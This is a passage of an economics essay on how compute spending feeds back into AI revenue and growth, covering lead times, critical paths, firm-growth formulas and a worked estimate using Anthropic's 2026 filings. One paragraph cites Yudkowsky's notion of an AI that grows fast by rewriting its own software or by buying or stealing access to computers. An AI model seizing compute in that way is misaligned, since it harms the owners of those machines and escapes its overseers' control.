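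The intervals are easy to measure wrongly. Champredon and Dushoff (2015), in *Intrinsic and realized generation intervals in infectious-disease transmission*, show that contact tracers get different intervals depending on whether they look forward from the infector or backward from the person infected. The same happens with compute, because most chips in a growing company are recent purchases, so young chips generate a disproportionate share of today's revenue. If the company in the example traced today's returns back to the date of payment, it would find an average delay of 3.2 years, shorter than the true 3.5 years it would find by following one year's purchases until they wore out.

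#### Fast and slow returns

A nuclear reactor shows how much a small share of slow returns can matter. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) describes the first reactor, which Enrico Fermi started up in Chicago on 2 December 1942. Each neutron led to an average of 1.0006 neutrons in the next generation. At that rate, the neutron level takes about 1,160 generations to double. It doubled every two minutes, so a generation lasted about a tenth of a second.

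That average combines two very different delays. Fission releases 99.4 percent of the neutrons immediately, and the other 0.6 percent come later, when the fragments of the split atoms decay. The immediate neutrons alone had a multiplication factor of 0.9946, so the reaction would have died out without the late ones. If the immediate neutrons alone had reached 1.0006, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second, about 1,200 times as fast as it did. Fermi knew this and pulled the control rod out in small steps.

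Yudkowsky borrows the nuclear engineering term *prompt critical* for an AI that can reinvest its gains quickly, by rewriting its own software or by buying or stealing access to existing computers, without waiting for a new chip factory. He says he does not mean the reactor as an argument by analogy, and it is not evidence about whether such an AI is possible. But the same arithmetic applies to any loop with both fast and slow returns.

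Suppose a dollar of compute brings back 90 cents after three months, from customers of an existing product, and another 30 cents after two years, from a better model. If the whole $1.20 came back after three months, compute would double in 11 months, but with this split it takes 2.3 years. Adding another 30 cents to the slow return would cut the doubling time to 16 months, while adding it to the fast return would cut it to 9 months, because the fast return would then exceed the dollar spent and the loop could grow from that return alone.

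### How long each step takes

In September 2025, Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* put rough figures on the delay between planning to use more compute and having it:

| Main step | Size of investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | under $30 million | close to zero |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
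| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building a new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

**Billing and renting.** Subscribers pay monthly in advance, while business customers commonly have 30 to 60 days to pay an invoice. Google Cloud took chip reservations between six hours and three days ahead, so an agent that rents chips could in principle complete its loop within a few weeks if chips were available. During the shortage of early 2026, customers had booked new capacity months before it opened.

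After chips are delivered, the buyer still has to install them and get them working. Futurum Group (2026), an analyst firm, surveyed 824 people who make decisions about data centre chips. About 62 percent of those buying compute needed at least four months from purchase to a new cluster's first output for real use, and only 6 percent needed less than two. Specialists can be faster. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the cloud company CoreWeave cut its installation time from about three months to weeks during 2025.

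Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) covers big American data centres that were expected to reach a gigawatt of power (enough for about a million homes) between one and 3.6 years after construction started. By November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put the time from empty land to operation at under two years for the largest sites.

Those delays are measured from the start of construction. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, warn that it can take more than four years from buying the land to delivering the data centre. Much of that time can be spent waiting for electricity. Lovely (2026), in *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?*, cites a US average wait of four years for power, compared with 18 to 24 months to build the shell.

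**Training.** Forethought estimates that a new frontier model takes about three months to train, but Epoch AI finds that the length of training runs has grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020 and should reach a sensible maximum of about nine months in 2027. Beyond that maximum, a developer does better to start later and use better algorithms and chips. For a fixed release date, a run of length *L* achieves an amount of training proportional to *L* × e^(−*gL*), where *g* is the rate at which algorithms and chips improve. This is highest when *L* = 1/*g*. Algorithms improve about threefold a year and chips about 1.35-fold per dollar, so *g* is 1.4 a year and the best length is 8.6 months. Given the uncertainty in those rates, it could be from 6 to 14 months.

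#### Do lead times grow with the loop?

Epoch AI's table implies that every tenfold increase in the scale of compute adds about a year to the lead time. For a company with the returns in the worked example, this would lengthen the doubling time from 1.8 years to 2.6 and then to 3.5 as the company grew a hundredfold. Epoch AI also made projections for OpenAI, whose compute spending had been growing 2.2-fold a year. If that growth continued, OpenAI would reach a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but accounting for longer lead times delayed the projected date to about 2035.

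The slowdown that Epoch AI forecast has not shown up so far. OpenAI tripled its data centre power in 2025, and Greg Brockman testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as the year before. Epoch AI's argument assumes that investors wait to see what one round of building earns before they pay for the next, but in 2025 and 2026 they didn't wait. The forecast is therefore a poor guide to companies with generous investors. Its logic still applies to a loop funded only by its own earnings, because a company cannot reinvest money that its last data centre has not yet made.

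### Delays that overlap

The cycle time is the length of the longest chain of steps in which each has to wait for the one before it, which project managers call the critical path. Adding up every delay on the list would give far too long a cycle, because many steps can happen at the same time. A company can order chips while builders put up the shell and the utility connects the power, but it cannot install the chips until the shell and the power are also ready.

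Suppose the shell takes 21 months, the chips 6, the power connection 48, and installation another 2 once everything is in place. Done one after another, these steps would take 77 months. If the first three start together, the site opens after 50 months, and getting the chips or finishing the shell sooner would not change that. If the company can generate its own power within 24 months, the site opens after 26. Speeding up the power further would then save at most three months, because the shell takes 21.

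Knuhtsen and colleagues give an example of one late step holding up everything else. In New Jersey, the developer DataOne planned to deliver the first 50 megawatts of a data centre for the cloud company Nebius in four months. The shell went up very fast, but suppliers delivered late and the cooling equipment took much longer to install. The job took 10 or 11 months, which is still quick for the industry.

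A campus for Oracle in New Mexico could not get permits for its gas turbines in time, so Oracle switched to fuel cells, which pollute less. The switch saved no time, because the fuel cells also run on gas and the pipeline had not been approved. Oracle had told investors to expect delivery in the first half of 2027, but Knuhtsen and colleagues expect the first power in 2029.

The slowest step determines the loop's speed only if the loop cannot run without it. A company waiting for a new data centre can still earn money from the chips it has, and can keep selling its current model while it trains the next, so the wait delays only the returns that depend on the new data centre. These are separate routes for money to come back, like the fast and slow neutrons, and each belongs in *b*(*t*) with its own delay.

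Opening a site in stages helps for the same reason. In the worked example, if half the compute arrives after 0.5 years and the other half after 1.5, the doubling time falls from 2.6 years to 2.2. Training can also overlap with building. Epoch AI thinks developers can, with some engineering effort, add new chips to a run that has already started.

#### When the clock starts

The lead time in the equation starts at payment, which often comes after the project begins. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt of server power costs about $44 billion, with $30 billion for computing hardware and $14 billion for nearly everything else, including the building, cooling and electrical equipment. If a company pays the $14 billion 1.5 years before the site opens, on average, and the $30 billion half a year before, its compute doubles in 2.1 years with the same returns as before. If it paid for everything 1.5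 years ahead, doubling would take 2.6 years.

Paying for the chips late is risky because a company that breaks ground before it has earned the money for them is relying on a forecast of its own revenue. If revenue falls short, the company will need outside finance or be left with an empty building.

### What goes wrong when a delay is left out

If we ignore the 1.5-year lead time in the worked example, the doubling time comes out at 1.3 years, half the true figure. The error compounds, so over ten years of steady growth we would predict a 195-fold rise in compute instead of a 14-fold one.

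The most tempting version of this mistake is to treat the payback period as the cycle time, which leaves out the wait between paying for a data centre and using it. In August 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told investors he had heard that AI data centres costing $50 billion were earning back their cost in less than a year. On the same call, according to SiliconANGLE's *Five thoughts on Nvidia's quarter* (2026), he said that land, power and buildings were "often two to three years out". The payback figure needs caution, because Huang sells the chips and was repeating something he had heard. Suppose the figure is right, a data centre returns its whole cost every year for four years, and its owner can reinvest all of it. Without a lead time, the owner's compute would double in 8.5 months. If the owner has to pay 2.5 years ahead, it would double in 2.1 years, about a third as fast.

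Leaving out a delay also distorts estimates of how much compute is in use. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 manufacturers had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million Nvidia H100s. About 16 million of those were working if chips take one quarter to go into service, and about 12 million if they take two. Dividing AI revenue by chips sold therefore underestimates revenue per working chip.

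Economic models can also go wrong by leaving out delays. GATE, a model of AI investment that largely omits construction time, implies that the best policy in 2025 was to invest $25 trillion in AI at once. Epoch AI calls this result dubious. If a model assumes that money turns into working compute immediately, the best policy in it will tend to be to spend the money immediately, even though no amount of money could have built the necessary chip factories within the year.

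In models where growth speeds up, leaving out a delay can change the kind of growth as well as its rate. In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) study a loop in which AI does all the research that improves AI software. With no delay and illustrative values from earlier work, capability becomes infinite after about 17 months. This *finite-time blow-up* is a sign that the model must fail before then. Adding a fixed delay between discovering an improvement and using it removes the blow-up, however short the delay.

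Ord's reason is that a loop with a minimum trip time can complete only finitely many trips before any given date, and each trip adds a finite amount. A blow-up would therefore need cycle times that shrink towards zero.

Growth can still be extremely fast despite a delay. With a delay of three months, Li and colleagues find that the *logarithm* of capability eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. At that rate, a system that had already improved 100-fold would reach roughly 10,000-fold after 6.4 months and 100-million-fold after another 6.4 months. Their proof applies only if every improvement passes through the delay before it speeds up research, so it does not cover a system that can also improve itself instantly in some way.

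## Using models of firm growth to check the estimate

Business economists have formulas for how fast a company can grow by reinvesting its earnings. The formulas use only figures from ordinary accounts, so they are a useful check on a growth rate from a model of the loop. Economists have also spent decades studying why companies often grow more slowly than their finances would allow.

### Two formulas for self-financed growth

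Robert Higgins, of the University of Washington, worked out in 1977 how fast a company can increase its sales without issuing shares or borrowing more heavily relative to its size. His *sustainable growth rate* is

growth rate = return on equity × share of profit retained

*Equity* is what the owners would have left if the company paid all its debts, and return on equity is the year's profit divided by equity. If a company starts the year with $100 of equity, earns $20 and pays half of that to its owners, it ends the year with $110. If its sales, assets and debts stay in the same proportion to equity, they can all grow by 10 percent too.

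Return on equity is itself the product of three ratios, as Carlson (2018) explains in *Business Growth and Liquidity*:

growth rate = (profit ÷ sales) × (sales ÷ assets) × (assets ÷ equity) × share of profit retained

The first ratio is the profit margin, the second is asset turnover and the third is leverage, which rises as a company relies more on debt. To grow faster than the formula allows, a company has to raise one of the four terms or sell new shares. Otherwise it runs short of cash, even if every sale is profitable.

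Neil Churchill and John Mullins described a different approach in *Harvard Business Review* in 2001. Their *self-financeable growth rate* is the cash a sale generates divided by the cash it ties up during one *operating cycle*, the time from receiving goods to collecting the customer's payment. Their example, an invented company called Chullins Distributors, has sales of $2,000 and spends $1,200 on goods and $700 on operating expenses, leaving a profit of $100. Fowler (2021) reproduces the company's accounts in *Three levers to generate more cash in business*.

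Chullins holds its goods for 80 days and waits another 70 for customers to pay, so its cycle lasts 150 days. For each dollar of sales:

- Goods cost 60 cents. Suppliers wait 30 days for their money, so Chullins has its own cash in the goods for 120 of the 150 days, which is equivalent to 48 cents for the whole cycle.
- Operating expenses cost 35 cents. They fall evenly over the cycle, so the average dollar is out for half of it, which is equivalent to 17.5 cents for the whole cycle.
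- The sale leaves 5 cents of profit.

Growth per cycle is therefore 5 ÷ 65.5, or 7.63 percent. With 2.43 cycles in a year, the annual rate is 18.58 percent without compounding. *Assessing Public Policy Impact on the Sustainable Growth Rate of New Ventures* (Garsson and Trailer, 2004) gives a compounded version, which comes to 19.6 percent for Chullins. In the loop's terms, Chullins has a gain of 1.076 and a cycle time of 150 days, and it doubles in 3.9 years.

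Fowler works through three ways to speed this up:

| Change | Cash tied up per dollar of original sales | Cash generated | Growth per cycle | Annual rate, not compounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.5¢ | 5¢ | 7.63% | 18.58% |
| Cycle falls from 150 to 140 days | 64.6¢ | 5¢ | 7.73% | 20.15% |
| Costs fall by 1.5¢ | 64.5¢ | 6.5¢ | 10.09% | 24.54% |
| Prices rise 1.5% with no loss of sales | 65.5¢ | 6.5¢ | 9.92% | 24.15% |

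In the second row the margin is still 5 percent, and Chullins grows faster only because its cash comes back sooner. Most of the improvement comes from fitting more cycles into the year. But the cost cut raises growth more. To match it through speed alone, Chullins would have to shorten its cycle to about 119 days, as we would expect from the doubling-time formula when the gain is close to one.

Higgins's formula gives a higher rate for the same company, 23.1 percent. Chullins ended the year with $533 of equity, so it must have started with $433 if it kept all its profit and raised nothing from shareholders. The rate is the product of its 5 percent margin, its asset turnover of 2.93 and its leverage of 1.58, measured against starting equity. Part of the gap comes from a $50 bank loan, which Higgins assumes will grow in step with the company. If the bank refuses to lend any more, the company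 can grow by only 20.7 percent, close to Churchill and Mullins's compounded rate. Carlson applied both formulas to a modified version of the example, a professional services firm, and got 23.0 and 22.8 percent, but the close agreement is partly luck.

Even the lower rate depends on 30 days of credit from Chullins's suppliers. If they demanded payment on delivery, the uncompounded rate would fall from 18.6 to 15.7 percent.

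### Matching the terms to the loop

| Firm models | Loop |
|---|---|
| Profit margin | Conversion losses between revenue and reinvestment |
| Asset turnover | Revenue per dollar of compute |
| Share of profit retained | Share of the remainder spent on more compute |
| Leverage | Outside finance |
| Operating cycle | Cycle time |
| Growth per cycle | Gain per cycle, minus one |

We can use the match to check the growth estimate for the company that owned $1 million of chips. It had revenue of $800,000 and other costs of $400,000. A quarter of its chips wore out, which its accountants should record as $250,000 of depreciation, leaving a profit of $150,000. The company spent $360,000 of its cash on chips and paid out the other $40,000, so it retained $110,000 of the profit. With no debt, Higgins's formula gives growth of 11 percent, while the gain formula gave 7.4 percent. The difference is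 the $36,000 premium the company paid for its new chips. Higgins's formula has no term for the price of new assets, so it will overstate growth whenever compute costs more than its value in the accounts.

A mismatch can also reveal an accounting mistake. If the accountants assumed that the chips would last six years when they last only four, profit would appear to be $233,000 and sustainable growth 19 percent.

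Leverage can speed up the loop's growth, but it also magnifies the effect of a fall in revenue. If a lender had provided half of the $1 million at 8 percent interest, the owners' equity would grow at 14 percent instead of 11, provided the lender kept lending in proportion. But if revenue then fell by a fifth, with the other costs falling in step and the payout unchanged, equity would grow by 3 percent without the loan and shrink by 2 percent with it.

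The operating cycle is the easiest term to match wrongly. Chullins is a distributor with only $25 of plant and equipment in its $682 of assets, so the operating cycle covers nearly everything it has to finance. An AI company with prepaid subscriptions could collect from customers before paying its own bills, and so appear able to finance very rapid growth, while waiting two years for the data centre it needs to serve more customers. Churchill and Mullins's method fits an agent that rents compute by the month, but for a company that builds its own data centres, the lead time has to be included separately.

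### Why companies fall short

Both formulas assume that a company can use all the money it has. Garsson and Trailer made the same assumption when they simulated a new venture that could sell everything it made and find workers and materials after a delay. The venture started with $10,000 and one employee, and after two years it had 87 employees and sales of $150,000 a week. When it had to absorb a sales tax of 8 percent instead of 7, weekly sales at the end were 25 percent lower. These figures are rough because the simulated orders came in waves, and in one run an added regulatory cost appeared to raise final sales by 7 percent. Garsson and Trailer describe the result as a best case and expect real growth over many years to be slower, with a shortage of management talent among the main reasons.

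The economist Edith Penrose made that argument in *The Theory of the Growth of the Firm* (1959). Managers need experience of working together, which a company cannot hire from outside. The existing managers have to train the new ones, which leaves them less time to run the business or plan its expansion. Economists call such costs of changing size *adjustment costs*. Suppose an experienced manager can spend a fifth of her time on training, and preparing one newcomer takes 0.8 years of an experienced manager's time. Management can then grow by 25 percent a year, however much money the company has. Because newcomers can later train others, Penrose's theory limits how fast a company can grow but sets no maximum size.

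This limit matters only to a company whose money would let it grow faster. It would not affect the chip owner growing at 7 percent a year, but it would affect the renter gaining 8 percent a month if twice as much agent work needed twice as many human managers.

Lockett, Wiklund and Davidsson (2007), in *Re-examining And Extending Penrose's Growth Theory*, tested the idea on 6,433 Swedish firms that had at least 20 employees in 1996 and had grown since 1987. They separated growth by acquisition from *organic* growth, in which a firm adds its own jobs. In years when a firm grew organically, faster organic growth in any of the previous three years was associated with slower current growth. Across all years, the effect was about the same size but too variable to be statistically significant. The clearer result could be distorted because it includes only years in which firms grew, and growth is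 the outcome being studied.

Adjustment costs may also be the wrong explanation. The economist Paul Geroski argued that they have little visible effect on growth rates. Lockett and colleagues think that firms also use up the easy opportunities close to their existing business and then have to search further away. They found that acquisitions went with faster organic growth, even though absorbing another company should take up a lot of managers' time. *Examining the Penrose effect in an international business context*, which followed Japanese companies in American industries, gives Penrose better support. It found that rapid expansion in one period slowed growth in the next where much of the industry's knowledge was hard to write down, as her theory would predict, and where globalisation and unionisation were high.

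Customer demand limits a company's growth, however well it is managed. A company that starts with 1 percent of its market and doubles its sales every year will have the whole market in under seven years, unless the market grows too. Competitors usually respond much earlier. If they force Chullins to cut its prices by 1.5 percent, its uncompounded growth rate falls from 18.6 to 13.0 percent. A 5 percent cut eliminates its profit and stops self-financed growth.

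### Size, luck and the persistence of growth

In 1931 the French engineer Robert Gibrat proposed that a company's expected percentage growth does not depend on its size. Economists can test *Gibrat's law* by fitting this relation to data on many firms:

size next year ∝ (size this year)ᵇ

Gibrat's law holds if *b* is one. Small firms grow faster than large ones if *b* is below one, and slower if it is above one. The exponent corresponds to the loop elasticity of an agent that rents its compute, so Gibrat's law implies that firms have an elasticity of about one. Comparing different firms in the same year differs from following one firm as it grows, but if reinvestment commonly had an elasticity well above one, the largest firms should be growing fastest.

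*The Relationship Between Firm Size and Firm Growth*, a study of employment in American manufacturing, weakly rejected the law for smaller firms and accepted it for larger ones. Correcting for firms that left the sample changed the results somewhat. Among the Swedish firms in their growing years, larger firms grew faster, although firms with more establishments grew more slowly.

Firms that disappear are a problem for all such tests. Santarelli, Klomp and Thurik distinguish two versions of the law, one that counts every firm and records exits as growth of −100 percent, and one that covers only survivors. If half of a group of small firms double in size and the other half fail, average growth is zero, but anyone who studies only the survivors will find growth of 100 percent. Forecasts for AI companies carry the same risk, because the companies people know about are the ones that lasted.

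The manufacturing study also found that most of a year's change in employment was permanent, but growth rates were largely uncorrelated from one year to the next. If one firm in ten grows very fast in any given year, and each year is independent of the last, only one in a thousand will do so three years running, or about six of the 6,433 Swedish firms. That sample includes only firms that grew over the decade as a whole, yet organic growth occurred in just 47 percent of the yearly observations. Organic growth averaged 10.9 percent a year, with a standard deviation of 76 percentage points.

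Fast growth may be more persistent at technology companies. It tended to persist among 85 American information and communication technology firms that survived from 1990 to 2013, though including only survivors favours that result. The history of other firms is therefore a reason to doubt a forecast that extends one year's growth over five, but not enough to rule it out. A forecaster should be able to name what will keep the gain high, such as contracts already signed or a cost advantage that rivals cannot copy soon.

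### If AI does the managing and hiring

Penrose's limit exists because experience passes slowly from one person to another. In *Transformative AI and Firms*, Chatterji, Rock and Talamàs consider what would change if companies had access to AI that surpassed people in most intellectual work. The model weights of such a system contain what it has learned, including skills that nobody could write down, and a company can copy them to another machine. A company that had trained one good AI manager could have a thousand as soon as it had the compute to run them. Most of the cost of doubling management would then be the cost of compute.

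Companies also take years to develop working routines. Chatterji and colleagues suggest that AI agents could shorten this time by building their own knowledge of how to coordinate. Beraja and Talamàs (2026) also expect AI to speed up organisational learning, which is slow and so holds back productivity and the movement of resources to better firms. A new company could design its work around AI from the start, whereas an established one would have to divert skilled people from current production to rebuild its processes. Adjustment costs might therefore fall much further for new companies.

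The limit could persist if some decisions still need a person. Farach (2026), in *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital*, models a manager who spends a share *c* of her time on each worker in her team:

*c* = *f* + (*c*₀ − *f*) ÷ (1 + *γK*)

Here *c*₀ is the share of the manager's time that each worker takes without AI, *K* is the amount of AI the company uses for coordination, and *γ* measures how well that AI works. The floor *f* is the share that goes on consequential decisions that nobody can easily try out first, such as whether a newspaper should run a contested story. The largest team she can manage is 1 ÷ *c*. If each worker takes 10 percent of her time without AI, she can manage 10 people. If *f* is 2 percent, AI can raise that number towards 50 but never beyond it.

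In that example, AI lets a fixed group of managers run a company five times as large. While the company uses up that extra capacity, it can grow faster than Penrose's limit would allow. Afterwards it again has to find and train people who can make the remaining decisions. Growth would be permanently faster only if *f* fell to zero or AI helped people learn to make those decisions sooner.

Nobody has measured *f*, as Farach acknowledges. He cites research on more than 3,100 American public companies that reduced their layers of management after adopting AI, which fits the model but would also fit a model with no floor. He also cites a benchmark by Pan and colleagues (2026) that tested AI models on choosing between ways to continue a piece of work. Average accuracy was 62.3 percent when the deciding evidence was already available and 21.0 percent when it would emerge only after substantial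 further work. This suggests that decisions of the second kind are hard to hand over to AI, but a model's accuracy does not measure how much of a manager's time they take.

AI would do less to ease the limits that customers and competitors place on growth. Chatterji and colleagues point out that a firm that adjusts more cheaply than its rivals earns extra profit only while that advantage lasts. If every company can copy AI managers, they may all expand and drive prices down sooner. A lone founder with a workforce of AI agents would compete with other founders who have the same agents. If widespread use of AI takes a lot of investment, it could also raise the cost of outside capital just as companies became able to spend it faster.

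It is unclear whether the loop would then run inside a few large companies or many small ones. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) describes a tendency towards concentration, because a firm can copy improvements in data and algorithms across all its agents. But Klein (2026), in *The Headless Firm*, predicts that in fields where knowledge changes quickly, business will move from large integrated companies to very specialised agents and thin firms that coordinate them. In that case, total spending on compute could grow rapidly while each company in the chain stayed small, so any one company's accounts would be a poor guide to the growth of the whole chain.

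## Worked estimate: an AI company that spends its revenue on compute

To calculate a company's gain, we need its revenue, its spending on compute and its other costs. Most AI labs keep at least one of these private. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had to publish its accounts when it prepared to sell shares to the public. The latest version is its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 2 November 2026.

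Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that Anthropic's revenue for July to September was $16.96 billion, up from $11.56 billion in the previous quarter and $1.38 billion a year earlier. The company went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third. Revenue was reportedly 2.08 times compute and infrastructure expense in the second quarter and 1.72 times in the third, so that expense was about $5.6 billion and $9.9 billion, respectively.

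Those ratios fit the other published figures. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives the first-half total, which leaves $3.4 billion for the first quarter. Compute would then be 55 percent of the $34.5 billion Anthropic spent in nine months, and MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) puts the share at more than half. MarketWatch also reports that compute spending rose 382 percent in a year, so it was about $2 billion in the third quarter of 2025.

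| $ billion | Q3 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 1.4 | 4.7 | 11.6 | 17.0 |
| Compute and infrastructure | 2.0 | 3.4 | 5.6 | 9.9 |
| Other costs | – | 3.0 | 5.0 | 7.7 |
| Revenue left after other costs | – | 1.7 | 6.5 | 9.3 |
| Revenue per dollar of compute | 0.68 | 1.40 | 2.08 | 1.72 |

Anthropic has so far rented most of its compute, so we can treat each quarter's compute as used up when the quarter ends. The gain is then the revenue left after other costs, divided by the compute expense. It was 0.51 in the first quarter, 1.18 in the second and 0.94 in the third, when revenue covered all other costs and 94 percent of the compute expense.

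Some of the other costs used no cash, including $2 billion of third-quarter charges for a programme that matches employees' donations. Without those charges, the gain is 1.15. Anthropic also pays its staff partly in shares. Deutscher (2026), in *Anthropic’s quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO*, reports an adjusted operating income of $2.5 billion, which excludes share-based pay and charitable contributions. This was $300 million higher than in the second quarter, but the gain on the same basis fell from 1.40 to 1.25.

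The adjusted figure is closer to the cash Anthropic had available for compute. But it leaves out share-based pay. Existing shareholders bear that cost because they end up owning a smaller part of the company, so the adjusted figure includes some outside finance. The gain fell between the two quarters on both measures.

The calculation should exclude the quarter's net loss of $23.3 billion. Most of that loss came from an accounting charge for the rising value of Anthropic's convertible notes (loans that investors can exchange for shares), and the charge used no cash.

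Another accounting choice affects revenue per dollar of compute but not the gain. Anthropic counts sales through cloud companies' marketplaces at the full price (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026, *Anthropic, First Read*). If a customer pays $100 and the marketplace keeps $20, Anthropic records $100 of revenue and $20 of cost, while another company might record $80 of revenue. Either way, $80 is left for compute.

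### How the assumed cycle time changes the gain

So far, we have matched compute with revenue from the same quarter. But compute used to train a model earns nothing until the model goes on sale. If we instead match the second quarter's compute with the third quarter's revenue, the gain is 9.3 ÷ 5.6, or about 1.7.

The table below repeats this estimate with longer delays. The money left after other costs is always the third quarter's $9.3 billion. The cycle time includes three months for that money to pay for the next quarter's compute.

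| Compute that gets the credit | Gain | Cycle time | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2026, $9.9 billion | 0.94 | 3 months | none, the loop shrinks |
| Q2 2026, $5.6 billion | 1.67 | 6 months | 8 months |
| Q1 2026, $3.4 billion | 2.7 | 9 months | 6 months |
| Q3 2025, $2.0 billion | 4.5 | 15 months | 7 months |

The same $9.3 billion gives a loop that shrinks or one that more than quadruples, depending on the delay, because Anthropic's compute spending was growing so fast that it was much lower in any earlier quarter. Spending on compute rose 77 percent from the second quarter to the third, and multiplying the same-quarter gain of 0.94 by 1.77 gives 1.67. The higher figure therefore mostly reflects how much more compute Anthropic bought.

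Assuming a long delay can therefore overstate the gain for a company that depends on investors' money. Suppose a company recovers only 60 cents of each compute dollar within the quarter, and investors pay for it to double its compute every quarter. Crediting each quarter's compute with the next quarter's revenue gives a gain of 1.2, although the company would collapse without its investors. The calculation is valid only if the earlier compute produced the later revenue.

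Anthropic recovers its spending on some compute faster than on the rest. Most of the company's revenue comes from customers who pay for the tokens they use, so the compute that serves them earns its return almost immediately. The second quarter's money would have paid for only an 18 percent rise in compute. Anthropic increased its compute by 77 percent because third-quarter customers paid for most of the difference, so that part of the loop runs in less than three months. Training takes longer to pay back, and a good model may keep bringing in revenue for several quarters.

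The best description would give training compute and the compute used to serve customers separate delays, using the growth equation for returns that arrive over several years, but we don't know how much compute went to each. The 0.94 figure leaves out the future value of training. The 1.67 figure counts sales as a return on the second quarter's compute alone, although they also depended on the third quarter's compute. It is also more sensitive to errors in the data. If second-quarter compute expense was half a billion dollars higher than the reported ratio implies, the 1.67 falls to 1.53, while the same-quarter gain for the second quarter barely changes.

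### What the next dollar of compute earned

Both gains are averages over all the compute in a quarter. Comparing the changes between quarters gets closer to a marginal return. From the second quarter to the third, revenue rose by $5.4 billion and compute spending by $4.3 billion, so each extra dollar of compute went with $1.26 of extra revenue. From the first quarter to the second, the figure was $3.15. After subtracting other costs, except the donation charge, the figures were $1.11 for the third quarter and $2.22 for the second.

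A forecast that used the second quarter's average would have missed that drop. However, a comparison of two quarters doesn't isolate the effect of compute either, because other things changed:

- **Rival models.** Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the slower growth mainly to a rough patch in the quality of Anthropic's models relative to its competitors', and mentions claims that customers use less AI in the third quarter. If so, the same compute would have earned more with a better model to run on it.
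- **Prices.** Lower prices on new models and contractual discounts reduced revenue growth by about $600 million, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. That is slightly more than the operating loss, though the lower prices may also have attracted some of the extra usage.
- **The cost of compute.** Anthropic bought $5 billion of the third quarter's compute on short-term commitments, which its filing describes as costing "significantly more than comparable compute" under its multi-year contracts.

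The higher price of short-term compute could explain much of the fall in revenue per dollar of compute. Anthropic's short-term compute cost $5 billion, about half of the quarter's compute bill, but the company has not disclosed how much of that was a premium over multi-year prices. If the short-term price was 13 percent higher, the premium would account for the operating loss. If it was 50 percent higher, the quarter's computing power would have cost $8.2 billion on multi-year contracts, and revenue per dollar of compute would have been 2.07, almost the same as in the second quarter. This comparison assumes that Anthropic used no short-term compute in the second quarter, though it probably used some. Still, higher prices can lower revenue per dollar of compute by a sixth even if each chip is as useful to customers as before.

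If expensive contracts caused the fall, Anthropic can reverse it as cheaper capacity arrives. If customers are running out of uses for Claude or moving to rivals, cheaper compute will help the margin but will not bring the growth back. The filing reports net revenue retention of about 900 percent, meaning that existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier. This is evidence against the idea that customers have run out of uses, but the figure covers a whole year, most of which came before the slowdown.

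When a company decides whether to buy more compute, the relevant price is that of the next purchase. If only short-term compute is available this month, the company pays the short-term premium on all the compute it adds, even though its average cost is lower.

### Paying more to get compute sooner

Deutscher reports that Anthropic usually books compute 12 to 18 months before it needs it. To order enough in September 2025 for the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic would have had to foresee that its quarterly revenue would grow twelvefold. It ordered too little, and then had to choose between paying a premium and turning customers away.

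In this hypothetical example, the premium for short-notice compute is worth paying. Suppose compute bought at the multi-year price returns 1.5 times its cost after three months of work, but the company has to pay 15 months before it arrives. Each loop takes 18 months, so the company's compute doubles in 31 months. Short-notice compute costs 25 percent more, which cuts the gain to 1.2, but it can start work at once. This shortens each loop to three months, so compute doubles in 11 months.

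The company grows faster if it pays a premium of up to about 40 percent to get compute sooner. At a 50 percent premium the gain is exactly one, so growth stops no matter how quickly the compute arrives. Anthropic's same-quarter gain in the third quarter was close to one.

A company can avoid both the wait and the premium if it signs contracts before it has earned the money and pays as the compute comes into use, but it then risks ordering too much. Nolan reports that Anthropic intends to replace its short-term compute with capacity from Anthropic Direct, its own dedicated infrastructure, as that comes online. While Anthropic is building, a gain calculated from expenses will look too high, because the company will pay for equipment long before all the depreciation reaches the income statement. The calculation will have to include capital spending separately.

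### Investors' money and the compute commitments

Investors pay for most of what AI labs spend, as Cunningham and colleagues note, but Anthropic was an exception for much of 2026. Mowshowitz calculates from the October version of the filing that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand, and that its cash flow in the first half of the year was positive, at $3.9 billion. It made an operating loss of $693 million over the same six months, so its accounts understate the cash coming in. Anthropic therefore used little outside finance to expand its compute in that period.

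Investors' money has instead allowed Anthropic to promise much larger future payments. Its purchase and lease commitments, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, total about $895.4 billion. According to MarketWatch, $69.8 billion of that is due by the end of September 2027 and $447.5 billion by the end of 2030, with the rest due by 2045. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports that the total excludes another estimated $150 billion to $175 billion in compute payments.

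The next year's payments average $17.5 billion a quarter, compared with the $9.9 billion that Anthropic spent on compute in the third quarter of 2026. If other costs take a third of revenue, as they did that quarter excluding the donation charge, Anthropic will need about $105 billion of revenue over the year to cover the payments. If revenue stayed at the third quarter's level, it would total $68 billion over the year. Revenue growth of 18 percent a quarter would close the gap, and revenue grew much faster than that, by 47 percent, in the disappointing third quarter.

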